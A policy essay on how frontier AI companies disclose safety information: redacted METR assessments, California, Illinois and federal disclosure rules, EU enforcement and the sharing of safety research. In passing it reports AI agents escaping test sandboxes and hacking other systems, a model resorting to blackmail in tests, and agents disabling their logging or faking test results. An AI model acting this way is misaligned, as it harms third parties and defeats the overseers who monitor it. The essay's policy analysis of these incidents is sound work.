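Voluntary assessments show how these choices work when a company has something it wants to protect. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, it was the first assessment of internal-deployment risk to cover several companies.

METR had to justify its questions in advance, and the companies controlled redactions. Both conditions limit the spread of sensitive information. Evaluators who must explain why they need a figure are less likely to collect it out of curiosity, and a company that controls redactions can stop an outsider from accidentally publishing a valuable method.

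An investigator who must justify her questions can miss important problems, because she often doesn't know what matters until she sees it. Suppose a company's monitoring system stopped recording one group of agents for a weekend. She might discover this by browsing the logs, but she would have trouble justifying a question about a failure she didn't know had happened. The company also learns from her questions what she suspects, which gives it time to prepare an answer.

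Readers can see when a company has blacked out a paragraph, but they can't tell when an evaluator was unable to ask a question. The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this by requiring its licensed verifiers to disclose in their reports any material limits on their access. The same requirement would be useful in voluntary assessments.

Companies are also difficult to compare when each controls its own redactions. If three companies let an evaluator report a type of failure and a fourth doesn't, the fourth may look safer. A common list of facts that no participant could redact would help, even if it covered only a few basics, such as whether the evaluator found a serious failure.

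### The evidence missing from the Anthropic assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic involved even more sensitive information. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It also received measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

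Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

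The public can still learn a good deal:

- METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is uncertain. As Lorica reports, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.
- Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.
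- METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.
- Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier research work.

This is enough to justify concern, but too little for an outsider to judge how much. A year at 1.1 times the old pace brings barely more progress than before, while a year at 2.9 times brings nearly three years' worth. The missing evidence might help readers choose between those possibilities. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment on the question that matters most for the coming year.

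Expert readers might have reached different conclusions. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. Outside criticism is most useful in such cases, since another statistician might notice an explanation that both teams missed.

A companion review shows how much a public summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

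The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading about how close the company was to its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could have told the public about that uncertainty without revealing how it trained its models.

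### Who could check the redactions?

METR could compare the published assessment with the evidence it had seen, and it had done similar work before. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts and found that Anthropic had marked the redactions accurately and that the publicly stated reasons justified them on balance.

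Such a check works only for material that a company removes from a finished text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered a February 2026 report in which Anthropic had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. That report still relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, so an unredacted report can be just as hard for an outsider to verify as a redacted one.

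Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic on November 27 about the redactions in the November assessment and requested the full report. Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

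The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy and gave the company until December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case against publishing the report, but argued that the company could still give it to a committee in private.

Byrne seems right about that. The danger of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it justifies withholding the evidence from a committee only if the committee might leak it. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room. Even with access, the members might need help interpreting the training measurements.

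The US Congress has stronger legal tools against an American company. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give elected officials the evidence without making it public, although a congressional committee can also leak.

The redactions also need to be reviewed later, because the loss curve Anthropic published in December may resemble figures it had removed in November. A fixed review date for each redaction would keep information from staying secret after the reason for withholding it has passed.

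### Trade secrets and compelled speech

A US legislature can't solve this problem simply by making companies publish everything, because the Constitution protects some trade secrets as property and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the leading trade-secret case, the Supreme Court held that if the government published a pesticide maker's health and safety data after promising confidentiality, it might have to compensate the company. The company had a much weaker claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure, because it had accepted disclosure as a condition of permission to sell its product.

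States can't always rely on this reasoning. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. The frontier AI laws largely avoid this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, gives developers less protection because it has no general exception for trade secrets. Since January 1, 2026, it has required them to summarize their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate size, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal information.

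xAI sued in federal court just before the law took effect. It argued that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, forcing it to speak, and using terms too vague to follow. In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown specifically enough how the required summary would expose its secrets. The law therefore stayed in force, but the decision was preliminary and did not settle the constitutional questions.

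The First Amendment arguments may matter more for safety reports. Under *Zauderer* (1985), governments have considerable freedom to make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products. Courts are stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court covering California found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

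The same court ruled against another California law that made online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful material. Those assessments were to go to the state in confidence, but the court still treated them as compelled speech. Tiered disclosure therefore doesn't automatically protect a law from a First Amendment challenge.

SB 53 is probably easier to defend in court than those laws. It mainly requires companies to describe their own procedures and test results, and it covers physical catastrophes and large financial losses rather than exposure to lawful speech. A law that made a company publish its opinion of how likely its models were to end civilization would be easier to challenge, so legislators who want their rules to survive should ask for facts that can be checked.

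### A confidential federal filing

In August 2026, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed a federal system that relies heavily on confidential reporting. ARI is one of the advocacy groups behind September's letter to Senate leaders. The system would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year.

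Under ARI's proposal, every covered company would publish a safety framework that met federal standards. It would also file a confidential report every three months on how far it had automated its AI research. If automation changed materially between reports, the company would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering the change. ARI modeled these duties on the reports that listed companies file with the SEC, both quarterly and promptly after certain events.

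The reports would focus on figures that someone could audit, such as the share of compute going to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates of how many hours of human research AI had replaced would only supplement these figures. Each report would also state what share of the AI's outputs people had examined, and whether the reviewers had enough time, information and authority to intervene.

ARI would require public summaries only for information about safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The government would publish combined figures for the industry. It would protect trade secrets from records requests and secure the filings according to their sensitivity. A company could face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

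This division fits the evidence on acceleration fairly well. The public would learn whether people were still checking the AI's work, but rivals would not automatically learn how much the AI had sped up a particular company. The government would also receive information that no state law clearly requires companies to disclose.

The proposal's success would depend heavily on how it defines a material change. In August, Anthropic privately estimated that its pace had slightly less than doubled, though the true figure was plausibly above two. Anthropic might have waited to report if the rule applied only once a company was confident it had doubled its pace. A better rule would require a report as soon as it was plausible that the company had crossed the threshold. Even the regular schedule could be slow, because a company moving at twice its former pace makes as much progress in one quarter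 as it used to make in six months.

One objection is that the companies would capture the regulator, so that it served their interests instead of the public's. Officials might depend on the companies for technical explanations, hope to work for them later, or want American firms to win a race with China. ARI would rotate government examiners and private verifiers, restrict their later employment at the companies they examine, and limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer. Verifiers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator.

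Those measures would help with bribery by salary and with auditors who fear losing a client. They would do less about a regulator that reads an alarming report and does nothing, because the public would never see the report. Congress could require that copies go to its own staff with security clearances and to an inspector general. The regulator could also publish how many reports led to an investigation, without naming the companies.

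Secrecy could hide other abuses. A president who knew which company was ahead could pressure it privately or favor a competitor. ARI complained that the Trump administration was regularly blocking model releases on unspecified criteria. ARI's plan to tie enforcement to written standards and court review would limit that kind of discretion, but only if Congress kept using its power to ask questions.

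The other major objection is that the government may not have enough skilled people. If the system covered six companies, officials would receive 24 regular reports a year. That is not many to read, but checking them would take much longer. An examiner might have to trace how a company counted autonomous work, sample the logs behind the figure, and decide whether a human reviewer could have understood thousands of changes.

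ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers, and would permanently keep some examination work inside the government. It admits that the government probably couldn't continuously examine every developer and risk by itself as the number of companies grew. Private verifiers would help once there were enough competent ones, but the plan is meant to work even if there never are.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the earlier federal draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI center and allowed it to pay some experts more than the normal government scale. ARI uses the same amount as the minimum annual training budget for a single company. With so little money, a regulator might do better to collect a few figures and check them properly than to require a long report that nobody has time to investigate.

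## How disclosures are checked and enforced

To check a disclosure properly, someone has to find out whether it exists, is complete and is true. Suppose Larkspur posts its transparency report on the day it releases Finch 3. Anyone can see that the report exists, but only someone who knows which tests Larkspur ran can tell that it leaves out one that went badly. To confirm the report's claim that Finch 3 complied with just 2% of dangerous requests, someone has to see the test records or repeat the test.

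An auditor can confirm a figure without rivals seeing it, so good checks can make up for some of the detail that companies withhold from the public.

| Check | Does the disclosure exist? | Is it complete? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the company's website | Yes | Only for basic items that the law lists | No |
| Illinois audit | Yes | Yes, against the law and the company's own framework | Partly, by comparing claims with records |
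| FRONTIER Act verifier | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the verifier also judges whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Government testing before release | No | No | Yes, for hacking ability |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Embedded assessors | No formal role | Often, within an agreed scope | Often, within an agreed scope |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, by demanding documents | Yes, by testing the model itself |

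California's SB 53 relies mainly on companies to describe themselves honestly. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi says the law empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Both descriptions are fair, because the attorney general can sue a company that lies, but the law doesn't require routine inspections of company records. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, which the law firm ZwillGen lists among the provisions SB 53 left out.

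### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois brought the audits back. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*:

1. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year.
2. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards.
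3. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and decides whether it has substantially complied with the law. The report explains each deviation and recommends improvements.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The law requires a company to follow its own framework, so an auditor should notice if Larkspur ran only four of the five tests it promised. But Larkspur would pass if it promised only easy tests and ran them all. The auditor also has few established standards to apply. Accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue, but nobody has settled how hard a tester must try to get past a model's refusals before the test counts as adequate.

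The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The law firm Cooley notes that Illinois bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest, but an auditor with only five or six possible clients still has a strong reason to please them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a system that randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Safety audits involve more judgment than pollution readings, which probably gives an auditor more room to be lenient.

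### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

Under the July text, which LegiScan carries, verification would work like this:

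- **Licensing.** A would-be verifier shows the Under Secretary its methods, its staff's qualifications and its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if those methods become obsolete, or if models the verifier approved turn out not to be safe enough.
- **Access.** The developer gives the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The assessment covers internal use as well as released models.
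- **Reports.** At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.
- **Fixes.** The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will change. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
- **Emergencies.** If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

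The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding.

The weak point is the verifier's standard, under which a developer's safeguards are "acceptable" if they make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might speed up cancer research could therefore pass with a higher chance of disaster than one that writes advertisements. The verifier would have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, and the developer would have a strong incentive to supply optimistic forecasts of the benefits. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to check.

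The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organizations would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them, so some protection makes sense. But verifiers' main reason to be careful would then be the threat of losing their license, and developers would still choose their own verifiers.

Checks also cover only what the law requires companies to address. The July bill's list of framework topics doesn't specifically mention containing models during tests. After an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pushed to add language on containment, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

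The July version would probably have displaced Illinois's audits, because it barred states from imposing their own auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's November revision should leave those audits in place. The revision's federal evaluation program could also give the government its own evidence to compare with private verifiers' reports.

### Government testing before release

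The federal government already tests some models before release, though developers take part voluntarily. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model crosses a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer releases it to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

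The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The article proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Adding an assessor would take more time, but the government would keep the final decision.

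Testing the model directly is a good way to catch a false claim. If Larkspur reported that Finch 3 couldn't find unknown flaws in software, government testers could check that themselves. But if the claim was false, the public would find out only if officials chose to reveal it. A test of hacking ability also doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Whistleblowers and records

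Employees are often the only people who know that a report leaves something out. In California, frontier developers may not adopt rules that stop certain employees from disclosing serious dangers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. Illinois has similar protections.

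California's AI law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who saw a falsified test result might not qualify. She could still rely on the state's general whistleblower law if she reported what she reasonably believed was a violation to the government. But if the company's conduct was dangerous without breaking any law, her position would be much weaker than a safety tester's.

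As introduced, the FRONTIER Act had no section on whistleblowers. It would let any member of the public, which could include an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary would have to review incident reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public. That seems backwards if the aim is to catch companies that don't report their own incidents.

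Investigators also need records. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as the work happens. Suppose Larkspur's staff ran a test three times and reported only the best result. An auditor could discover this a year later from an automatic log of every run. If the only record was one the staff wrote after choosing which run to report, the auditor might never learn of the other two.

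### Fines and false statements

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all punish some kinds of dishonesty. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act's general ban, as introduced, covers only false statements that developers knowingly make in transparency reports. A prosecutor would usually need internal messages or a witness to prove that the developer knew a statement was false.

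| Law or bill | Maximum civil fine | Who can seek it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for violating an emergency order | US attorney general; participating state attorneys general can also seek the $1 million fines |
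| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that continued for 60 days could cost the company $60 million, or about 13 hours of revenue. The European maximum would be $1.2 billion. Even a small fine can embarrass a company and start an expensive investigation, but only the European penalty is large enough for the money itself to matter much to the biggest developers.

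### The European Commission's powers and first inquiries

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, who may use the interface that customers use or, where necessary, inspect source code. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, which addresses omissions more directly than the American laws do.

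The first major test of enforcement may come soon. In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4 Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

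Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to this kind of testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether a laboratory test that accidentally reached other companies' systems counts as real-world testing. If the exemption applies, the Commission's powers will be weakest while a company is still finding out what its new model can do.

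### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have recently given outside evaluators access that no law requires. One of them, Anthropic, said in its October 15 update on independent evaluators that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared these staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

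OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

An embedded assessor can notice things that a visiting auditor wouldn't know to ask about, such as a test that staff discussed for weeks but left out of the final report. METR's presence at both companies could also help it spot differences in how they measure the same thing. But an assessor can miss problems that fall outside the agreed scope. For example, someone OpenAI has invited to study a model's reasoning may have no access to the security team's records.

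Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only write a report, which the company may partly redact, as happened in November. An AI company could also decline to renew an assessor's contract after a critical report, so if legislators intend to rely on assessors, the law should protect their access. Even legal authority helps only if officials use it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

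### What companies have disclosed so far

Two studies from December 2025 give the most detailed scores for what companies disclose, though neither measures compliance with a particular law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than vague ones ("we may consider"). Other members of the research team reviewed each initial set of scores.

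Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework but hadn't done so.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately held a young industry to a demanding standard, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a company is failing to do 82% of what it should. They scored documents, not conduct, which could underrate a careful company with a short framework and overrate a careless one that broke its promises. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had committed to share its evaluation results. Their employer, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.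 The scores are still easy to check, because the researchers give their reasons for all 780 of them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power, which are often method information. Because the index covers these topics as well as safety, a low score is weaker evidence that a company is hiding something about safety.

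An early dispute under SB 53 shows why vague frameworks are hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could work autonomously for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. An auditor could check how OpenAI had tested for autonomy, but someone would still have to decide what the framework required.

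Official evidence about SB 53 should start to appear in 2027. From January 1 of that year, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymized summary of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Outsiders can't compile their own count of incidents because the incident reports are confidential.

### Paperwork, bad news and weak standards

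Critics of transparency mandates worry that companies will produce documents for lawyers without changing how their engineers work. Some evidence supports this. Cooley advises developers that their existing system cards may satisfy many of Illinois's disclosure requirements. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework," but Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Companies have a reason to promise less in the binding document because they can be fined for breaking those promises.

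Defenders of mandates can reply that an existing document becomes more useful once a company can't quietly abandon it and auditors compare it with what employees do. This reply is good for Illinois, which requires audits from 2028, but weaker for California, which requires none. To reduce paperwork, a legislature could ask for a few facts that an auditor can check, such as how many of the promised tests the company ran and who could have stopped a release.

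A more worrying objection is that companies may stop looking for problems. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Suppose an optional test costs Larkspur $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw whose disclosure would cost $30 million in lost sales. The expected cost of running the test is then $3.2 million, of which $3 million comes from disclosure. Larkspur might still run it to avoid a worse surprise later, but its lawyers could cite that cost as a reason not to. The European inquiries could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because those inquiries followed incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves.

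Requiring a minimum set of tests is the best way to keep companies from avoiding bad news by not testing. None of the state laws requires such tests, and the EU Code does so only in part. Regulators can also be more lenient with a company that reports a problem than with one that hides it. American aviation has done this since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. An AI version should have similar limits, so that a company that recklessly releases a dangerous model can't escape punishment by reporting it.

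Critics also fear that a law will entrench today's weak practices. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, replies that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require one particular testing method. It would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods and revoke the licenses of those whose work failed. That makes it easier to adopt better tests. But verifiers might also compete by being lenient, and the government might notice only after something had gone wrong.

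A regulator can prevent some of this by setting minimum standards and raising them. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and would require a review every year. The standards could rise a long way without anyone inventing new practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

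California has to make similar choices in implementing SB 53. According to Ziosi, the main ones are which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports so that officials see the serious ones first. The state will also need to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models, but few people have the expertise. Since working on the Carnegie study, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives the incident reports, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI. The state benefits from hiring such people, but they may soon have to check the work of former colleagues.

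## Sharing safety research between developers and with outsiders

If an auditor confirms that Larkspur's monitor catches 95% of attempts by the company's agents to switch off their logging, the public has good reason to believe Larkspur's report, but other companies' agents are no safer. To help make those agents safer, Larkspur would have to share its safety research, such as how the monitor works, which attempts it misses and how to test a similar one.

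Transparency mandates mostly require companies to report on their own safety. CSIS sees a consensus forming in American states and abroad around publishing safety frameworks. None of the state laws or federal bills described so far appears to require developers to share safety research that others could use. Competitors may learn something from a published framework, but a company can comply without disclosing any useful techniques.

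The EU comes closest, in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers who sign the Code "recognise the advantages" of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but that line is in the preamble and doesn't commit them to sharing anything. They must keep a detailed description of their safeguards, which the AI Office can ask to see. When they look for risks in a new model, they must consider relevant information that the Office has sent them. The Office could therefore pass one developer's warning to the others, within the limits of its confidentiality rules, though the Code doesn't require this.

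A real duty to share research would meet strong opposition. In June, the industry group NetChoice told Roll Call that the auditing and data-sharing requirements in the first federal draft could already put trade secrets at risk.

### The case for sharing widely

Secrecy makes companies repeat one another's work. If five companies each spend 20 researcher-years on the same problem, they spend 100 in total when 20 might have been enough. Some repetition is useful, because a result that holds on two companies' models is more trustworthy. Secrecy also wastes the time of academics and nonprofits, who have to guess what the companies are doing. They may repeat work that a company finished a year ago, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume a company must have solved it.

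Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. A company may test a monitor only on its own models and conclude that it works, and an outsider may then find that it fails on another model.

Sharing safety research probably helps companies with weak safety teams the most. The public bears the risk from the least careful developer, so a technique that only the most careful one uses leaves much of the danger in place. A careless company that can't copy a safeguard may go without it. This weakens the argument that secrecy helps by forcing every company to build its own safety team, which would understand its techniques better and leave fewer people to work on capabilities.

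### What is known about unpublished safety work

Much of the public evidence comes from *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The essay uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety research for commercial reasons, and suggests several motives:

- A company with a reputation for safe models might lose customers if rivals could copy its techniques.
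- A company that expects stricter laws might save a technique that would let it comply before anyone else.
- If a safeguard works but costs too much to use, publishing it invites the question of why the company doesn't use it.
- Publishing a problem without a solution is bad publicity. One reader pointed to the hostile news coverage that Anthropic received after reporting that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests.

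These are guesses by the writer, who says that more ordinary explanations may account for most unpublished work. Papers take a long time to write, a lot of safety engineering isn't novel enough for one, and busy teams use their results internally first. There are also good reasons for secrecy. Some results would help people misuse models or build stronger ones, and preliminary findings can cause false alarms. Models may also learn to misbehave from training on descriptions of AI misbehavior.

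The evidence about particular companies is anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right, because the work French-Owen described mainly concerned practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao acknowledged that he was unusually willing to ignore such pressure.

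The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing and wait six months to release "strategic" papers on generative AI. That rule was not specifically about safety research. Two Anthropic researchers told the essay's writer that they were largely free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

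This shows that companies keep some safety research internal, but not how much they keep, how important it is or how often the motive is commercial. The essay proposes counting safety papers over time. That would help, but only someone who can see the unpublished work could tell whether a falling count meant that a company was hiding more research or doing less.

According to the essay, the evidence of hoarding is clearer among self-driving car companies. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in the industry about why companies rarely share crash data. They found that companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one interviewee called data "the new gold." Interviewees also worried that the way a company collects and labels its data would reveal how it trains its models. One complained that autonomous cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same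 data over and over."

The comparison with carmakers fits only some AI safety research. A carmaker can charge more for cars that crash less. Businesses will likewise pay for an AI model that doesn't fake its test results, so AI companies have a reason to keep research on that to themselves. But as a reader of the essay argued, customers have little reason to pay extra for a model slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because everyone shares that benefit whether they buy the model or not. A company would therefore gain little by withholding research useful only against catastrophes. The essay's writer replied that the two kinds of research are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to its own tasks is a warning of something worse, but it is also a nuisance that customers would pay to avoid.

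The essay's older examples from the car industry concern a different failure. General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch for about a decade before it recalled the cars, and it paid compensation for 124 deaths. GM hid a defect in its own product, and an ordinary duty to report would cover that.

### Soares's case for closing some research

Nate Soares, who proposed closed networks, supports interpretability research but thinks it could become dangerous if it succeeds. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But if the field came to understand AI well enough to make a real difference to safety, he argued, it would probably find major capability improvements first. Researchers would need to start working in private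 before they found those improvements.

Soares wanted to build a network across organizations whose members would promise not to use their understanding to advance the capabilities frontier and would share freely with one another. He conceded that restricting the spread of insights does hinder research. He accepted that open publication could in principle both bring powerful AI sooner and improve the odds of surviving it, but doubted that it did in practice. He considered it much more important to stop the open publication of research that directly advances capabilities, and left researchers to weigh the drawbacks for themselves.

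The best of several objections from the essay's readers concerns how tools improve. If progress in interpretability depends on a few big insights, a small group can find them in private, but software usually improves because thousands of people use it, complain and fix small things. The reader who made this point would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for every developer being able to look inside its models easily.

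Others doubted that the danger was large. One said that interpretability had no record of improving AI systems, and another knew of only two papers in which it had improved language models, both from the same laboratory. These objections are about past research, so they don't answer Soares's claim about the future. The second reader also reported that the danger could grow, because developers may look to interpretability for ideas as models become too expensive for trial and error.

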